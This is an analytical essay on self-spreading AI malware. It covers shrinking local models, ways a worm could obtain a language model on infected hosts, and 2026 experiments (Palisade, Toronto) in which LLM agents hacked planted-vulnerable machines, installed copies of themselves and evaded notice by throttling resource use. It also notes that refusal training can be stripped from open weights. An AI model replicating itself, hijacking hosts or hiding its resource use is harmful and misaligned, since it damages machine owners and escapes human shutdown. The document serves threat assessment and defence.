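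Li tested this by asking 89 open-weight models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, 1,400 questions that ranged from the capital of Portugal to the specialities of little-known computer scientists. Scores rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Benjamin and Lawrence confirmed the relationship but found it somewhat weaker. In mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted knowledge much better than the number active for each token. A model like Gemma 4 26B can therefore generate text as fast as a 4-billion-parameter model and keep most of the knowledge that its full size allows, but only if the host has enough memory for the whole model.

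Small models also made something up more often when they did not know the answer, according to Benjamin and Lawrence. This weakness became visible when Li's scoring was corrected. The test deducted a point for a wrong answer but nothing for admitting ignorance. With negative scores left in, models under a billion parameters averaged about −0.39 on a scale that runs up to 1, and those above 500 billion averaged about 0.51. A worm's model might invent a command or a setting for an unfamiliar device, and the worm would then waste time on it or crash the host. The worm could look up documentation online instead, but only if the host has internet access and the model has enough working memory for what it finds.

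Some small models are also built to handle less context. According to Google, the smallest Gemma 4 models accept up to 128,000 tokens, half as many as the medium-sized ones. Even this may be too much in practice, because the devices that need a small model usually have little memory left for the cache.

### How fast is the limit loosening?

In two years, a laptop may be able to run a model as capable as one that needs a data centre today. Several trends contribute to this, and some have more room to continue than others.

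Most of the gains from quantisation have already been made. Going from 16 bits to 4 made models four times smaller, and also faster, because each token requires less reading. That reduction can't be repeated, because it would leave only one bit per weight. Rounding a finished model can also reduce its quality. Google therefore trains some versions of Gemma with the rounding already simulated, so that the model learns to compensate, and says they perform nearly identically to the originals. The smallest Gemma 4 needs 11.4 GB at 16 bits and 2.9 GB at 4, while a text-only version for phones, with some layers at 2 bits, needs 0.84 GB.

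Better training has made a much larger difference. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure it with what they call capability density:

density = effective size ÷ actual size

A model's effective size is the number of parameters that a model from a fixed reference series would need to get the same score. If a model with 3 billion parameters does as well as a reference model with 6 billion, its density is two. To find effective sizes, Xiao and colleagues trained a series of small reference models and worked out how prediction error fell as model size increased. They then used well-known open models to relate prediction error to test scores. This let them convert a test score into a prediction error, and that error into an effective size.

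Across 29 open models, the smallest number of parameters needed for a given score halved about every 3.3 months. For example, four months after Mistral-7B came out, MiniCPM-1-2.4B matched or beat it with 35% of the parameters. If the trend held, a score that takes 26 billion parameters today would take about 2 billion a year from now, and a 26-billion-parameter model could match today's 5-trillion-parameter models in roughly 25 months.

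There are good reasons to be wary of that extrapolation. The reference models that Xiao and colleagues trained all had fewer than a billion parameters, so the effective size of any large model lies far outside their range. The data end in 2024, and the five tests covered school and university knowledge, logic, mathematics and short programming problems, none of which resembles hours of work as an agent. Some of the researchers work at ModelBest, and Tsinghua University notes that the team has released its own dense models for small devices, including MiniCPM. Benjamin and Lawrence call the paper "very suspect", though they have not explained why in detail.

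Still, progress since then has been fast. In Epoch AI's data, Mistral 7B scored 18% on GPQA Diamond in 2023, which is worse than guessing. An 8-billion-parameter model based on Qwen3 scored 61% in May 2025, almost double GPT-4's 31% in June 2023. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at an estimated 1.8 trillion parameters, about 220 times as many as the Qwen3-based model. A 3.3-month halving time would have predicted about a 140-fold reduction in parameters over the same period. This is one exam and a favourable example, but it shows that the densing law was not wildly wrong about this kind of test.

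However, part of the improvement comes from letting models generate more reasoning before they answer. The 8-billion-parameter model is a reasoning model, and GPT-4 in 2023 was not. A fast GPU can easily generate a 20,000-token answer, but Findley's server would take over an hour. A small model can therefore make up for some of its lack of size by writing more, but this helps a worm least on slow machines, where it most needs a small model.

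Another measure of the trend is how long it takes before a model as good as today's best can run on a home computer. Epoch AI found that the best open models for a single gaming GPU costing under $2,500 trailed the best models overall by 6 to 12 months, depending on the test, in data up to August 2025. For open-weight models of any size, it has since put the average lag at four months from January 2026 onwards. Both figures probably understate the lag. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions are public but 8 to 10 months on private ones, which developers cannot train for. Epoch AI also warns that small models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks. A lag of about a year on real tasks seems a safer guess, though attackers still wouldn't have to wait long.

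The same progress is visible on a single machine. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the best open-weight model that would run on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory, far more than a typical laptop has. The best model's score on a general index of ability rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 two years later, with no change to the hardware. The essay describes this as a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, but a score of 20 doesn't mean twice the intelligence of a score of 10.

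Zhou and Freeman estimated in October 2026 that small models would match GLM-5.2 at self-replication by the end of the year, assuming that small models keep improving at their historical rate. GLM-5.2 is a larger open-weight model that could complete the whole self-replication process in simplified tests.

### Cheaper is not the same as smaller

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated that the cost of reaching a given AI benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at 66% per quarter, and the rate slows to 32% per quarter two years later. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), draws on five benchmarks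 in mathematics, science and games of skill. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a smaller fall, 5- to 10-fold per year, and notes that much of the progress on benchmarks came from models that cost more to run.

A 13-fold fall in price does not imply a 13-fold fall in size, although the densing law gives a similar factor of about 12 per year. Prices also fall when chips improve and when companies compete, and Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new level of ability until rivals catch up. Data centres also save money by serving many customers at once, because they fetch each weight from memory once and use it for a whole batch of conversations. A worm running one conversation on one stolen computer gets none of that saving. The fall in price makes it cheaper for criminals to rent AI, but it is weak evidence of what they could fit on somebody else's machine.

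Better home hardware helps a worm directly, but the "AI PCs" now on sale help less than one might expect from the name. They have a neural processor, a chip that does the arithmetic of AI models quickly while using little power. This speeds up reading the prompt, where arithmetic is often the bottleneck, but does little for writing the output, which depends on how fast the computer can fetch weights from memory. The amount of memory matters more. Microsoft requires at least 16 GB in its Copilot+ PCs, just short of the 17 GB that LM Studio lists for Gemma 4 26B. A 4-bit Gemma 4 12B would fit, since its weights need only 6.7 GB. The number of machines that can run a useful model is growing as people replace old computers and as useful models get smaller.

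### What does not shrink

These trends reduce the size of the model needed for a fixed task, but they haven't made the best models smaller. Developers use more efficient training methods both to make small models as good as last year's large ones and to make large models better. It is unclear whether frontier models have grown since 2023. The figure of 5 trillion parameters would make them almost three times the size of GPT-4, while Benjamin and Lawrence's corrected estimates would make them slightly smaller than GPT-4. Either way, they are far too large for a home computer.

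Stored knowledge hasn't become more compact either. Li checked whether newer models knew more obscure facts than older ones of the same size, as would be expected if the densing law applied to facts. Across 96 open-weight models, the release date made no measurable difference. Benjamin and Lawrence tested this result most thoroughly, and it held when they allowed for differences between developers and between model families and when they changed the scoring. They conclude that recall of rare facts at a given size did not improve between 2023 and April 2026, while scores on more procedural tests, such as programming, often improved dramatically.

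This probably favors attackers over defenders, because breaking into computers and installing software is largely procedural. A model can lose facts such as when National Pingtung University of Education opened and still write a working script. A worm could also look up much of the information it needs about a particular device in manuals.

The size of the best models gives defenders a lasting advantage. A company can rent a frontier model to search its own software for flaws, while a self-contained worm is limited to a model that fits on its host. If frontier models find the flaws that a small model could exploit, and people install the fixes in time, the worm's task gets harder even as its model improves. As WannaCry showed, getting people to install the fixes may be harder than finding the flaws.

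## What would such malware have to take from its hosts?

An AI worm needs a network connection and somewhere to run its harness, and almost any computer can provide both. Its other needs depend on how it gets access to a model. It could query a commercial model over the internet, use a model already installed on the host, or bring its own weights. It could also run its model on a few infected machines with GPUs and have weaker machines send queries to them, or split one model across many small devices. Some of these options depend on a third party who can cut the worm off, while others need only the infected machines.

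| Source of reasoning | What it takes | Which hosts qualify | Third party who could cut it off | What a defender might see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial model | A little bandwidth, and often somebody's paid account | Almost any device that is online | The AI company | Connections to the AI company from an unexpected program |
| Model already installed | Memory and processor time | Machines that came with a model or whose owner installed one | The software vendor | An unexpected program using the model, but no traffic to an AI company |
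| Weights that the malware carries or downloads | Disk space, memory, processor time and one large transfer | Machines with enough memory for the model | The website that hosts the weights, or nobody if the infected machines pass them on | A large transfer, a large new file and high memory use |
| A few infected GPU machines | Most of a GPU on a few hosts, a little bandwidth on the rest | Almost any device, if the worm also controls a GPU machine it can reach | Nobody | A busy GPU, and traffic between machines that rarely communicate |
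| One model split across many devices | Some memory on each device and constant bandwidth | Groups of devices with steady connections | Nobody | Constant traffic between devices that should be idle |

Malware that uses a commercial model takes the least from its host and gets the best reasoning. *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* (Fishbein, 2026) reports that some malware already does this. But if the AI company closes the account, every copy of the worm that shares it loses its model. Attackers can steal access instead of paying for it. QiAnXin XLab's *NadMesh Botnet Analysis* describes a self-spreading network of infected machines, first seen in July 2026, that collects access to AI services as it grows. Malware that uses stolen access is still parasitic, but whoever pays for the account bears most of the cost.

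### Using a model that is already installed

Attackers often use legitimate programs already on a machine because these attract less attention than new ones, a practice security researchers call "living off the land". In *Living Off the LLM*, Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues (2025) expected attackers to start using on-device language models in the same way. Dreadnode's prototype, LOLMIL ("Living Off the Land Models and Inference Libraries"), did this on a small scale.

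LOLMIL used Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters that takes up about 2 GB at 4 bits per parameter. LOLMIL's only task was to find a badly configured service running with administrator rights on a Windows PC, exploit it, and create a file as proof. It succeeded, and the developer concluded that autonomous malware with no outside infrastructure was "fairly straightforward to implement".

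The model had a lot of help, though. According to Clark, most of the work went into writing tools that let the "relatively dumb" model navigate Windows and a prompt that made it perform well. The developer had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, refine the prompt repeatedly, so a far larger model did some of the thinking in advance. The task also specified what kind of weakness Phi-3-mini should look for, whereas a worm would have to choose between many kinds on unfamiliar machines.

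The developer also wrote that the technique was limited "for now" to high-end workstations, such as the developer's own gaming desktop, and to Copilot+ PCs, which come with a language model. Copilot+ PCs made up only 2.3% of the Windows machines sold in early 2025, according to figures from the research firm IDC in Engadget's *Microsoft's Copilot+ AI PC plan fizzled, but it still served a purpose*. The share has probably risen since. In the British sales figures in TechTarget's *AI laptops gain momentum as retailers report summer sales surge* (2026), 31% of notebooks were "AI-capable" and 30% of those were Copilot+ PCs, or about 9% of all notebooks.

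Forecasts for "AI PCs" are much higher, but they cover a broader class. Gartner (2025) expected AI PCs to reach 55% of the market in 2026, while Futurum Group (2025) noted that the vast majority of those being shipped fell below the Copilot+ standard. All of these figures are shares of sales. The share among PCs in use is lower because people keep a PC for years, and it is rising more slowly now that shipments are falling. Levytam (2026), in *MacBook Neo Helps Apple Gain PC Market Share Despite Shipment Decline*, gives a 21% fall in worldwide shipments for the third quarter of 2026. Copilot+ PCs will also soon be harder to count. Bowden (2026) reports in *Microsoft backs away from Copilot PC branding as OEMs abandon the label* that Microsoft no longer uses the name for its new Surface computers, although they support all the same features.

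The developer's limit is now out of date, at least for small models, because the Chrome browser can download a Google model called Gemini Nano to ordinary PCs. According to Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025), the browser estimates how fast the computer's GPU is, then downloads either a version with about 4 billion parameters or a smaller one with about 2 billion. Some computers without a suitable GPU can run the model on their main processor, but those that don't meet the requirements don't get it. There is no reliable public count of the computers that have the model. The figure of 500 million devices in TechBriefly (2026) is an assumption a critic made to estimate the carbon emissions from the downloads.

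Fleshman and Lucas (2026), in *Living off the Local Model*, tested what an intruder already on a PC could do with Gemini Nano. On a laptop with an 8 GB GPU, the model handled a prompt in about 1.4 seconds, or 3.7 seconds on the main processor. When sorting files, it flagged 93% of those that contained passwords or keys, though about a third of its alarms were false when the harmless files included convincing decoys.

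The model was less good at deciding what to do. In a simulated operation, it had to read a password from a photograph, open an archive with it and find a secret key in one of five files. It succeeded in 60% of trials when given only a general goal, and in 82% (41 of 50) when given a numbered plan and a harness that ticked off each completed step. In a separate test, when none of the available tools suited a request, the model invented a plausible-looking use for one of them a quarter of the time. Fleshman and Lucas conclude that the model reliably carries out a plan that a person supplies but is unreliable at making its own. This makes it poorly suited to an AI worm, which has to plan for itself.

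The software vendor could also remove the model. Chrome deletes Gemini Nano if disk space runs low or an organisation's policy disables it, even in the middle of a task. But organisations have to choose that policy, and Google declined to fix the problem that Fleshman reported because its security rules don't cover attackers who can already run programs as the computer's user. The model runs without network traffic, so defenders have to watch the computer itself for signs such as a script starting the browser for no obvious reason. Fleshman and Lucas suggest that browsers should show when the model is in use, as they already do for the camera and microphone.

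Some people install larger models themselves, and these models would be more useful to an attacker. PromptLock, a proof-of-concept ransomware program, used a locally hosted copy of gpt-oss-20B to write its scripts. Splunk's *PromptLock PoC Ransomware* advises organisations to treat programs that run such models as critical assets and restrict access to them.

### Bringing a model along

Malware that carries its own weights does not depend on a vendor, but it needs room for them on its host. *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (Hortea, Romano and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models with 20 million to 1.5 billion parameters to study how small such a model could be. The researchers chose the upper limit so that a model could load without setting off alerts about memory or processor use. At that limit, the weights take up 3 GB at 16 bits per parameter, or 0.75 GB at 4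 bits.

The models had to write short programs for two jobs that malware does after it has broken in, listing the files on a machine and creating a backdoor. Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, the largest of the seven, did best. It produced at least one working Python program in every set of five attempts at either job when the researchers gave it worked examples and set out the task as an algorithm. Anyone who can describe the algorithm could also write the program, so the model contributes variety more than planning. Variety has some value to an attacker because antivirus software often recognises malware by code it has seen before. Even so, Hortea and colleagues consider models of this size too demanding for widespread use in malware today, though they expect that to change.

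A worm with a better model can store the model on just the machines that have room for it, as the worm that Guan and colleagues built did. A printer or a camera can still be a useful host, because it only has to run the harness and pass messages. This concentrates the theft on the GPU machines, whose owners may lose most of their capacity, while the owner of a camera loses almost nothing.

Splitting one model across many devices, as Anthropic did with TV boxes, spreads the burden more evenly but requires much more communication between them. It works best with a few fast machines and a good connection. Exo Labs, a company whose software runs AI on people's own hardware, linked two powerful desktop computers so that one processed the prompt and the other generated the answer. According to Clark, the pair ran a model with 8 billion parameters 1.9 times as fast as one of the machines alone,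 and 2.8 times as fast as the other. Hijacked household devices are unlikely to be as fast or as well connected.

### How much can a parasite take?

Biologists describe a trade-off between how much a parasite takes from its host and how long the host stays useful. A parasite that takes more can often reproduce faster, but it may kill the host before it can spread much. For example, the myxoma virus, which Australia released in 1950 to control rabbits, at first killed almost every rabbit it infected. Within a few years, less deadly strains had become the most common, because rabbits that lived longer gave mosquitoes more time to carry the virus to others.

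For a worm, the same trade-off looks like this:

new infections per host = new infections per day × days until removal

Running the model harder lets a worm infect more machines per day, but it usually shortens the worm's time on the host because the owner is more likely to notice. A worm that uses a quarter of the processor, and so works at a quarter of its full speed, has to stay four times as long to infect the same number of machines. Slowing down is worthwhile if the worm would be caught in a day at full speed but can stay for a month at quarter speed, but not if nobody would have looked for a month anyway.

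The closest precedent is cryptojacking, in which malware or a script in a web page mines cryptocurrency on other people's processors. *Web-based Cryptojacking in the Wild* (2018) describes mining as a form of "parasitic computing". Cryptojacking is common. The security company SonicWall counted 66.7 million attacks in the first half of 2022, according to Carrier Management (2022). The Block's *Cryptojacking attacks surged 399% over past year, report finds* (2023) gives a rise that would put the figure for the first half of 2023 at about 330 million. Wolff's *Latest Threat Intelligence Navigates the Relentless Surge in Cybercrime* gives a rise of 659% for 2023 as a whole.

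Those are attacks that one company detected, and the number of infected machines is unknown. More recent figures use a different measure. Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q2 2026. Non-mobile statistics* reports that miners targeted more than 213,000 users in three months, about three times as many as ransomware did.

Victims of cryptojacking often don't notice it, because many miners limit how much processing power they use. *A first look at browser-based Cryptojacking* (2018) found that most mining scripts in web pages used around 25% of the visitor's processor, which was low enough to escape attention. By default, the mining software used the whole processor, and scripts that did this soon drew complaints. Signs of mining include a slow computer and a battery that runs down quickly. Administrators can also use monitoring software that looks for the pattern of work mining creates on a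 processor or GPU.

An AI worm can only partly copy the way miners limit their use of a host. It can run its model slowly, but even a slow model needs all of its weights in memory. A 13 GB model on a PC with 16 GB of memory would leave so little for other programs that the owner would probably notice the first time they opened a browser. The model file can also attract attention by taking up disk space. beSpacific's *Chrome's AI features may be hogging 4GB of your computer storage* (2026) quotes a report in The Verge that people who noticed unexplained drops in their free storage had traced them to Gemini Nano, a much smaller model that Google had installed openly.

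Slowing down also delays an attack more on a weak machine. At a quarter of its full speed, Findley's old server would take forty minutes instead of ten for each agent step, and almost three days for an attack of 100 steps. The worm would have time to run such a slow attack on a server that nobody looks at, but not on a laptop that its owner closes every evening.

In other ways, an AI worm can take less from its hosts than a miner does. Mining earns very little per machine. In the same 2018 study, a company that ran a miner on some 11,000 unused web addresses earned $7.69 in three months. People rarely stay long on such pages, but *End-to-End Analysis of In-Browser Cryptojacking* (2018) also found that mining earned websites far less than advertising. Miners therefore need many processors for a long time. An AI worm only has to run its model when there is a decision to make, and it keeps spreading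 if each host leads to slightly more than one new infection on average. Once a host has passed on the infection, the worm could leave the model there idle or delete it.

A worm also has less need to stay hidden if it can spread quickly. WannaCry made its presence obvious by encrypting its victims' files, but by then it could already have copied itself to other machines. Avoiding detection matters most when a worm needs its hosts to stay infected, such as when its copies depend on a few GPU machines. If the owner of one of those machines notices the infection, dozens of copies may lose access to the model they were using.

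### Does it have to be a parasite?

An attacker could rent GPUs from a cloud company, or buy some, to run the language model, and have every infected machine send its prompts there. The hosts would then only need to run the harness, so Clark went too far in thinking that the size of language models would force self-replicating malware to take its computing power from its hosts. *AI Replication* (Rohlf, 2024), a security researcher's essay on how an autonomous AI might get computing power, describes taking over other people's machines as only one of the options. The AI could also pay for computing with money from legitimate work or from crime.

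Renting GPUs would be affordable on a small scale. If a GPU costs $2 an hour and can serve 50 infected machines, each machine costs the attacker about $1 a day. An attack on a company with 1,000 computers would cost less than $1,000 a day, which is little compared with the average ransom of about $5 million that Rohlf gives for 2024. A worm on 100,000 machines would need 2,000 GPUs and cost $96,000 a day. Rental costs rise with the number of infected machines, whereas a parasitic worm gains computing power whenever it infects another suitable machine.

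A single large ransom would pay for rented computing for 100,000 infected machines for over seven weeks, so money is probably not the main obstacle. Renting leaves a trail, because the cloud company has records of the account, the payment and the connections, and every infected machine has to connect to the rented GPUs. Investigators who examine one infected machine may be able to trace those connections, and the cloud company can then shut down the model for all of them. False names, stolen payment cards and hosting companies that ignore complaints make this harder, but an order for 2,000 GPUs is difficult to hide from the company that supplies them. Buying the GPUs avoids the cloud company, but it costs more upfront and leaves the attacker with hardware that the police can seize.

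Rohlf points out that the threat of arrest, which deters some criminals, would not deter a runaway AI. But a cloud company could close an AI's account as easily as a person's. An AI that paid for its computing power honestly would also have to earn enough to cover the rent, in competition with companies that can use better models. Rohlf thought in 2024 that no existing model could find and exploit software flaws well enough to take computing power by force. That is no longer true, but his account of the alternatives still holds, and it suggests that parasitism is a choice rather than a necessity. An attacker who wants to break into one company can rent a model and accept the risk of losing access to it. Parasitism is attractive to someone who wants a worm that can keep growing without a budget and that no company can switch off.

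## What have experiments on machines with GPUs shown?

Experiments in 2026 showed that a language model can break into a badly protected machine, install itself there and start a copy that attacks the next one. A model that fits on a single data-centre GPU could do this, and in one design most of the infected machines did not need a GPU. But the researchers planted the weaknesses and nobody defended the machines, so the results are good evidence that an AI worm can work but much weaker evidence of how one would fare against a real company.

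### From copying to breaking in

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai told agents to make working copies of themselves. An agent running Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in half of its trials, and one running Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B succeeded in 90%. Air and colleagues note that the Fudan group later reached 70% with Qwen2.5 32B, a model less than half that size. The task was closer to installing complicated software than to spreading a worm, because the agents did not have to break into anything.

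In 2025, the AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* identified four abilities that an AI system would need to replicate on its own: obtaining its weights, installing itself on new machines, getting the money or computing power to run there, and keeping its access. The institute tested seven frontier models on 20 families of tasks, such as opening a cloud-computing account or setting up copies that could set up further copies. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 families. This is a generous measure, because a model that succeeds in only 7% of its tries would meet it.

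The models handled cloud companies' websites well, but none could fool a simple identity check of the kind that banks use. An AI trying to support itself would have to get past such checks, but someone who writes a worm can avoid them by downloading an open-weight model and running it on stolen hardware. Some of the hardest tasks in RepliBench therefore have little to do with AI worms. The institute also tested each ability separately. It argued that a model that failed some of the tasks probably could not replicate, but did not claim that a model that passed them all could.

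Neither group had an agent break into a machine and then install itself there. Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, combined the two steps in May 2026.

### Palisade's chain of machines

In most of Palisade's runs, an agent on one machine attacked a second machine that ran a web application with a single planted flaw. The agent had to find the flaw, use it to get login details, take full control of the second machine, copy a model and a harness onto it, and start the model. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests.

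The table gives the results for the first target. The third column leaves out runs in which the model refused the task, as Air and colleagues do in their headline figures. The last column counts those runs as failures.

| Model running the agent | Model it installed | Success, without refusals | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 0 of 25 (0%) | 0 of 26 (0%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
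| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 (0%) | 0 of 127 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
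| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |

The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. A closed model such as Opus 4.6 can therefore start a chain of infections, but Qwen has to carry out the next attack, and Qwen succeeded in only 19% of its runs against the same target.

News reports often quoted the rise from 6% for Opus 4 to 81% for Opus 4.6, which was released nine months later. Casanova-Mazet, an outside expert interviewed by Live Science, called this trajectory the new part of the work. The comparison is mostly fair, because both models attacked the same target with the same kind of harness and installed the same weights. Each model had only 36 runs, so the true rate was probably between 2% and 18% for Opus 4 and between 65% and 90% for Opus 4.6, but the difference is much too large to be chance.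 If the four runs that Opus 4.6 refused count as failures, its score falls to 72.5%, still 12 or 13 times that of Opus 4.

Opus 4.6 improved on Opus 4 only in the steps after the break-in, which were copying the model and getting it to run. Both took control of the target almost every time, Opus 4 in all 36 of its runs and Opus 4.6 in 35 of 36, so hacking did not improve, and on a target this easy it hardly could have. Opus 4 got the weights across in only 8 runs and had a working model at the end of 2, while Opus 4.6 got them across in 35 and had a working model in 29. The gain was therefore in moving and installing a large model, a step that many people expected to hold AI worms back. None of the closed models copied itself.

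The table's comparison of Qwen3.6-27B with GPT-5.4 is less fair and does not show which is better at the task. Air and colleagues write that Qwen3.6-27B "matches" GPT-5.4, since both succeeded in 33% of runs. But the open-weight models used different harnesses and passed the installation to a second agent with a fresh context, while each closed model did everything in one session. GPT-5.4 also had to install a model more than four times as large as the one that Qwen3.6-27B copied.

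The results for the open-weight models matter more for an AI worm, because these are the models a worm could carry. Qwen3.6-35B has the same number of parameters as Qwen3.5-35B, which never produced a working copy, so newer training improved the result without making the file larger. The size of the weights still caused some failures. When open-weight agents failed at the copying stage, it was usually because they had filled their context or the transfer had timed out.

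Refusals limited the models less than the last column suggests. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62% of its runs against the first target but in none against the second, and Qwen3.6-35B never refused. Air and colleagues add that anyone with the weights can remove the safety training that causes these refusals.

### How far the chain could go

For a worm to keep spreading, its copies must also be able to copy themselves. To test this, Air and colleagues saved the state of a machine after a successful copy, then launched an attack from it on a new target with a different flaw. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of runs at the second link in the chain and 6% at the third. The copies had lost little of their ability to break in, since they took full control of the target in more than 90% of runs at both links. They mostly failed when handing over to the agent that was to do the copying, or during the copying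 itself.

The group also rented four machines with GPUs in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on the first. It spread to the other three in 2 hours and 41 minutes without help, using a different flaw each time, and the researchers then stopped it. This shows that a model can spread from machine to machine over the ordinary internet, but one success is not enough to estimate how often it would. If each step had a one-in-three chance of working, three in a row would succeed on the first try about 4% of the time, though a real worm could keep trying after a failure.

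The researchers told the agent which machine to attack, so it did not have to search for victims. Every target had a suitable GPU, enough disk space and login details stored where the flaw would expose them. Air and colleagues acknowledge that real web applications rarely store login details there. They think that finding GPU servers that are both reachable and vulnerable would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory, but they did not test this.

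They also say Qwen3.6-27B runs on consumer-grade hardware, but they ran it on a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory. Their claim relies on Epoch AI's estimate for gaming cards, which assumes less text in memory than an agent would soon need to keep there.

### The Toronto worm

Guan and colleagues at the University of Toronto built a worm that runs its language model only on infected machines with GPUs. They released it in a simulated company network of 33 virtual machines. Twenty were Linux servers and workstations, five were Linux machines that represented hosts with GPUs, four ran Windows, and four imitated small devices such as a printer and a camera. The researchers planted at least one weakness in each machine. Some weaknesses were well-known software flaws, including the one behind WannaCry, and others were general mistakes such as default passwords and careless settings. The worm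 started on one machine with no information about the other machines or their weaknesses.

The worm used an open-weight model from 2025, which the researchers have not named. They used a version quantised to fit on one 80 GB GPU and gave it no extra training. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, and nobody helped the worm after it started. On average, it identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, took full control of 23.1 hosts and started a working copy of itself on 20.4. The longest chains of infection reached seven generations, in two of the runs, and the average was about five.

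Guan and colleagues write that the worm exploited "73.8% of the network", but the 23.1 hosts it exploited are 70% of the network's 33. Dividing 23.1 by the 31.3 vulnerabilities identified gives 73.8%, so the figure seems to be the share of identified vulnerabilities that the worm exploited. A set-up error made one host impossible to exploit in ten of the runs, but allowing for this raises the share of hosts only to 71%. Fortune's *A new AI powered computer worm* (2026) repeated the higher figure as nearly three-quarters of the network, while The Hacker News described it as a share of the hosts that the worm "actively targeted", which is closer. The error in the percentage is small and does not affect the main result. The researchers correctly report that the 20.4 hosts that ended up running a copy are 62% of the network.

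### Many failures, many tries

Single attacks were much less reliable than these totals suggest. The worm identified the weakness in 82% of its attempts, but only 44% of its attempts to exploit one succeeded. In two-thirds of the failures, it chose a reasonable approach but then wrote faulty code or used a tool wrongly. Clark multiplied the success rates of the three stages, from finding the weakness to starting a copy, and got about 37% for a complete attack.

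That figure fits a typical host better than a typical attempt, because it uses averages that count every host equally, and the worm made far more attempts on hard hosts than on easy ones. Across all 33 hosts, 337 of 996 break-in attempts succeeded, or 34%. Since 88% of break-ins led to a working copy, about 30% of attempts produced one.

The worm nevertheless reached most of the network because its copies kept returning to hosts that other copies had failed to take. It succeeded in all 15 attempts on one host, but in only one of 54 on another. Retrying is easy when nobody reacts to a failed attack, but it is slow. Each host required hundreds of calls to the model, and the worm took about five days to reach half of the network.

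The malware's success also varied by type of machine. By the end of the week, it controlled the small devices in about 83% of cases, but the Windows machines in only about half. This variation matters because the test network was not much like an ordinary office network. Its four Windows machines all ran server versions of Windows, and none was an ordinary PC.

Three of the hosts had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm took full control of these hosts in 41 of 67 attempts, because its harness could look up published information about the flaws. A worm with fixed code would have needed a new version from its author to exploit them. For two of the flaws, a single document with public instructions was enough. Guan and colleagues say that their worm does not look for unknown flaws.

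### Why the harness mattered

Many researchers had dismissed models that fit on one GPU as too weak for this sort of attack. Guan and colleagues agree that such models have serious weaknesses. The models lose track of the goal in long tasks, repeat failed attempts, forget passwords they need later and write code that does not run.

The harness makes up for much of this. It divides an attack into stages and gives the model only the information that matters for the current one. It records what the worm has found, checks that each stage has succeeded before the next begins, and makes the model drop an approach that keeps failing. It can also supply facts that a larger model would have memorised. A small model may correctly identify what is wrong with a server but be unable to write the command it needs. With the right reference material, it can often complete this step.

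The worm compensates for the loss of knowledge in small models by keeping its facts in ordinary files, which take up little space, and using the model's weights mainly for reasoning. Guan and colleagues hypothesize that earlier tests underestimated small models by giving them simple harnesses and isolated puzzles. They base this largely on the failures they saw while developing the worm. Testing the same model with the harness's functions removed one at a time would provide stronger evidence.

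The model made so many mistakes in copying the worm that the researchers added routines to the harness to do most of the job, and left the model to deal with whatever went wrong. The 88% success rate in copying therefore partly reflects their programming. It also isn't comparable with Palisade's rates, because most of the Toronto copies consisted of the harness alone, without the 119 GB of weights.

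The researchers withheld the code and the details of the design, so an attacker would have to build something similar. This is a real obstacle, but it may not last, because Air and colleagues used general-purpose harnesses without adapting them to the task, and Qwen3.6-27B still copied itself in a third of its runs.

### Where the computing power came from

There is less evidence that the worm could run on stolen computing power than that it could spread. The researchers had only 30 GPUs for 15 simultaneous runs, so in the main experiment the five "GPU hosts" did not have real GPUs. All copies of the worm sent their queries to a shared pool outside the simulated network. Guan and colleagues justify this by assuming that the worm had already captured GPU machines elsewhere.

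They tested the missing step separately. They put real GPUs in the five hosts, gave the worm the hosts' administrator passwords, and had it install the model, start it and launch a copy that used it. This worked in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). In the same tests, the worm launched a copy without its own model in 30 of 32 attempts. Most of the difference came from difficulty getting the model's software to run on an unfamiliar machine, a step at which Palisade's agents had often failed too.

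Together, the two experiments give a rough estimate of how much of its own computing capacity the worm could have supplied. In the main runs, it took control of the GPU hosts in 56 of the 65 cases where this was possible. If it had then installed its model 68.8% of the time, it would have ended the week with working models on about three of the five GPU hosts. By the researchers' figures, three such GPUs could answer between 9 and 18 requests at once, depending on the type, and the shared pool could answer about 10 for each run. So the pool probably didn't provide much more capacity than the worm could have captured by the end of the week.

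However, the worm could use the pool from the first hour. A worm that began with one GPU would have had to share it among all its early copies. Guan and colleagues accept that their worm may have spread faster in the main runs than such a worm could. No single experiment has yet shown a worm break into a GPU host, install its model there and rely on that model to infect the machines around it.

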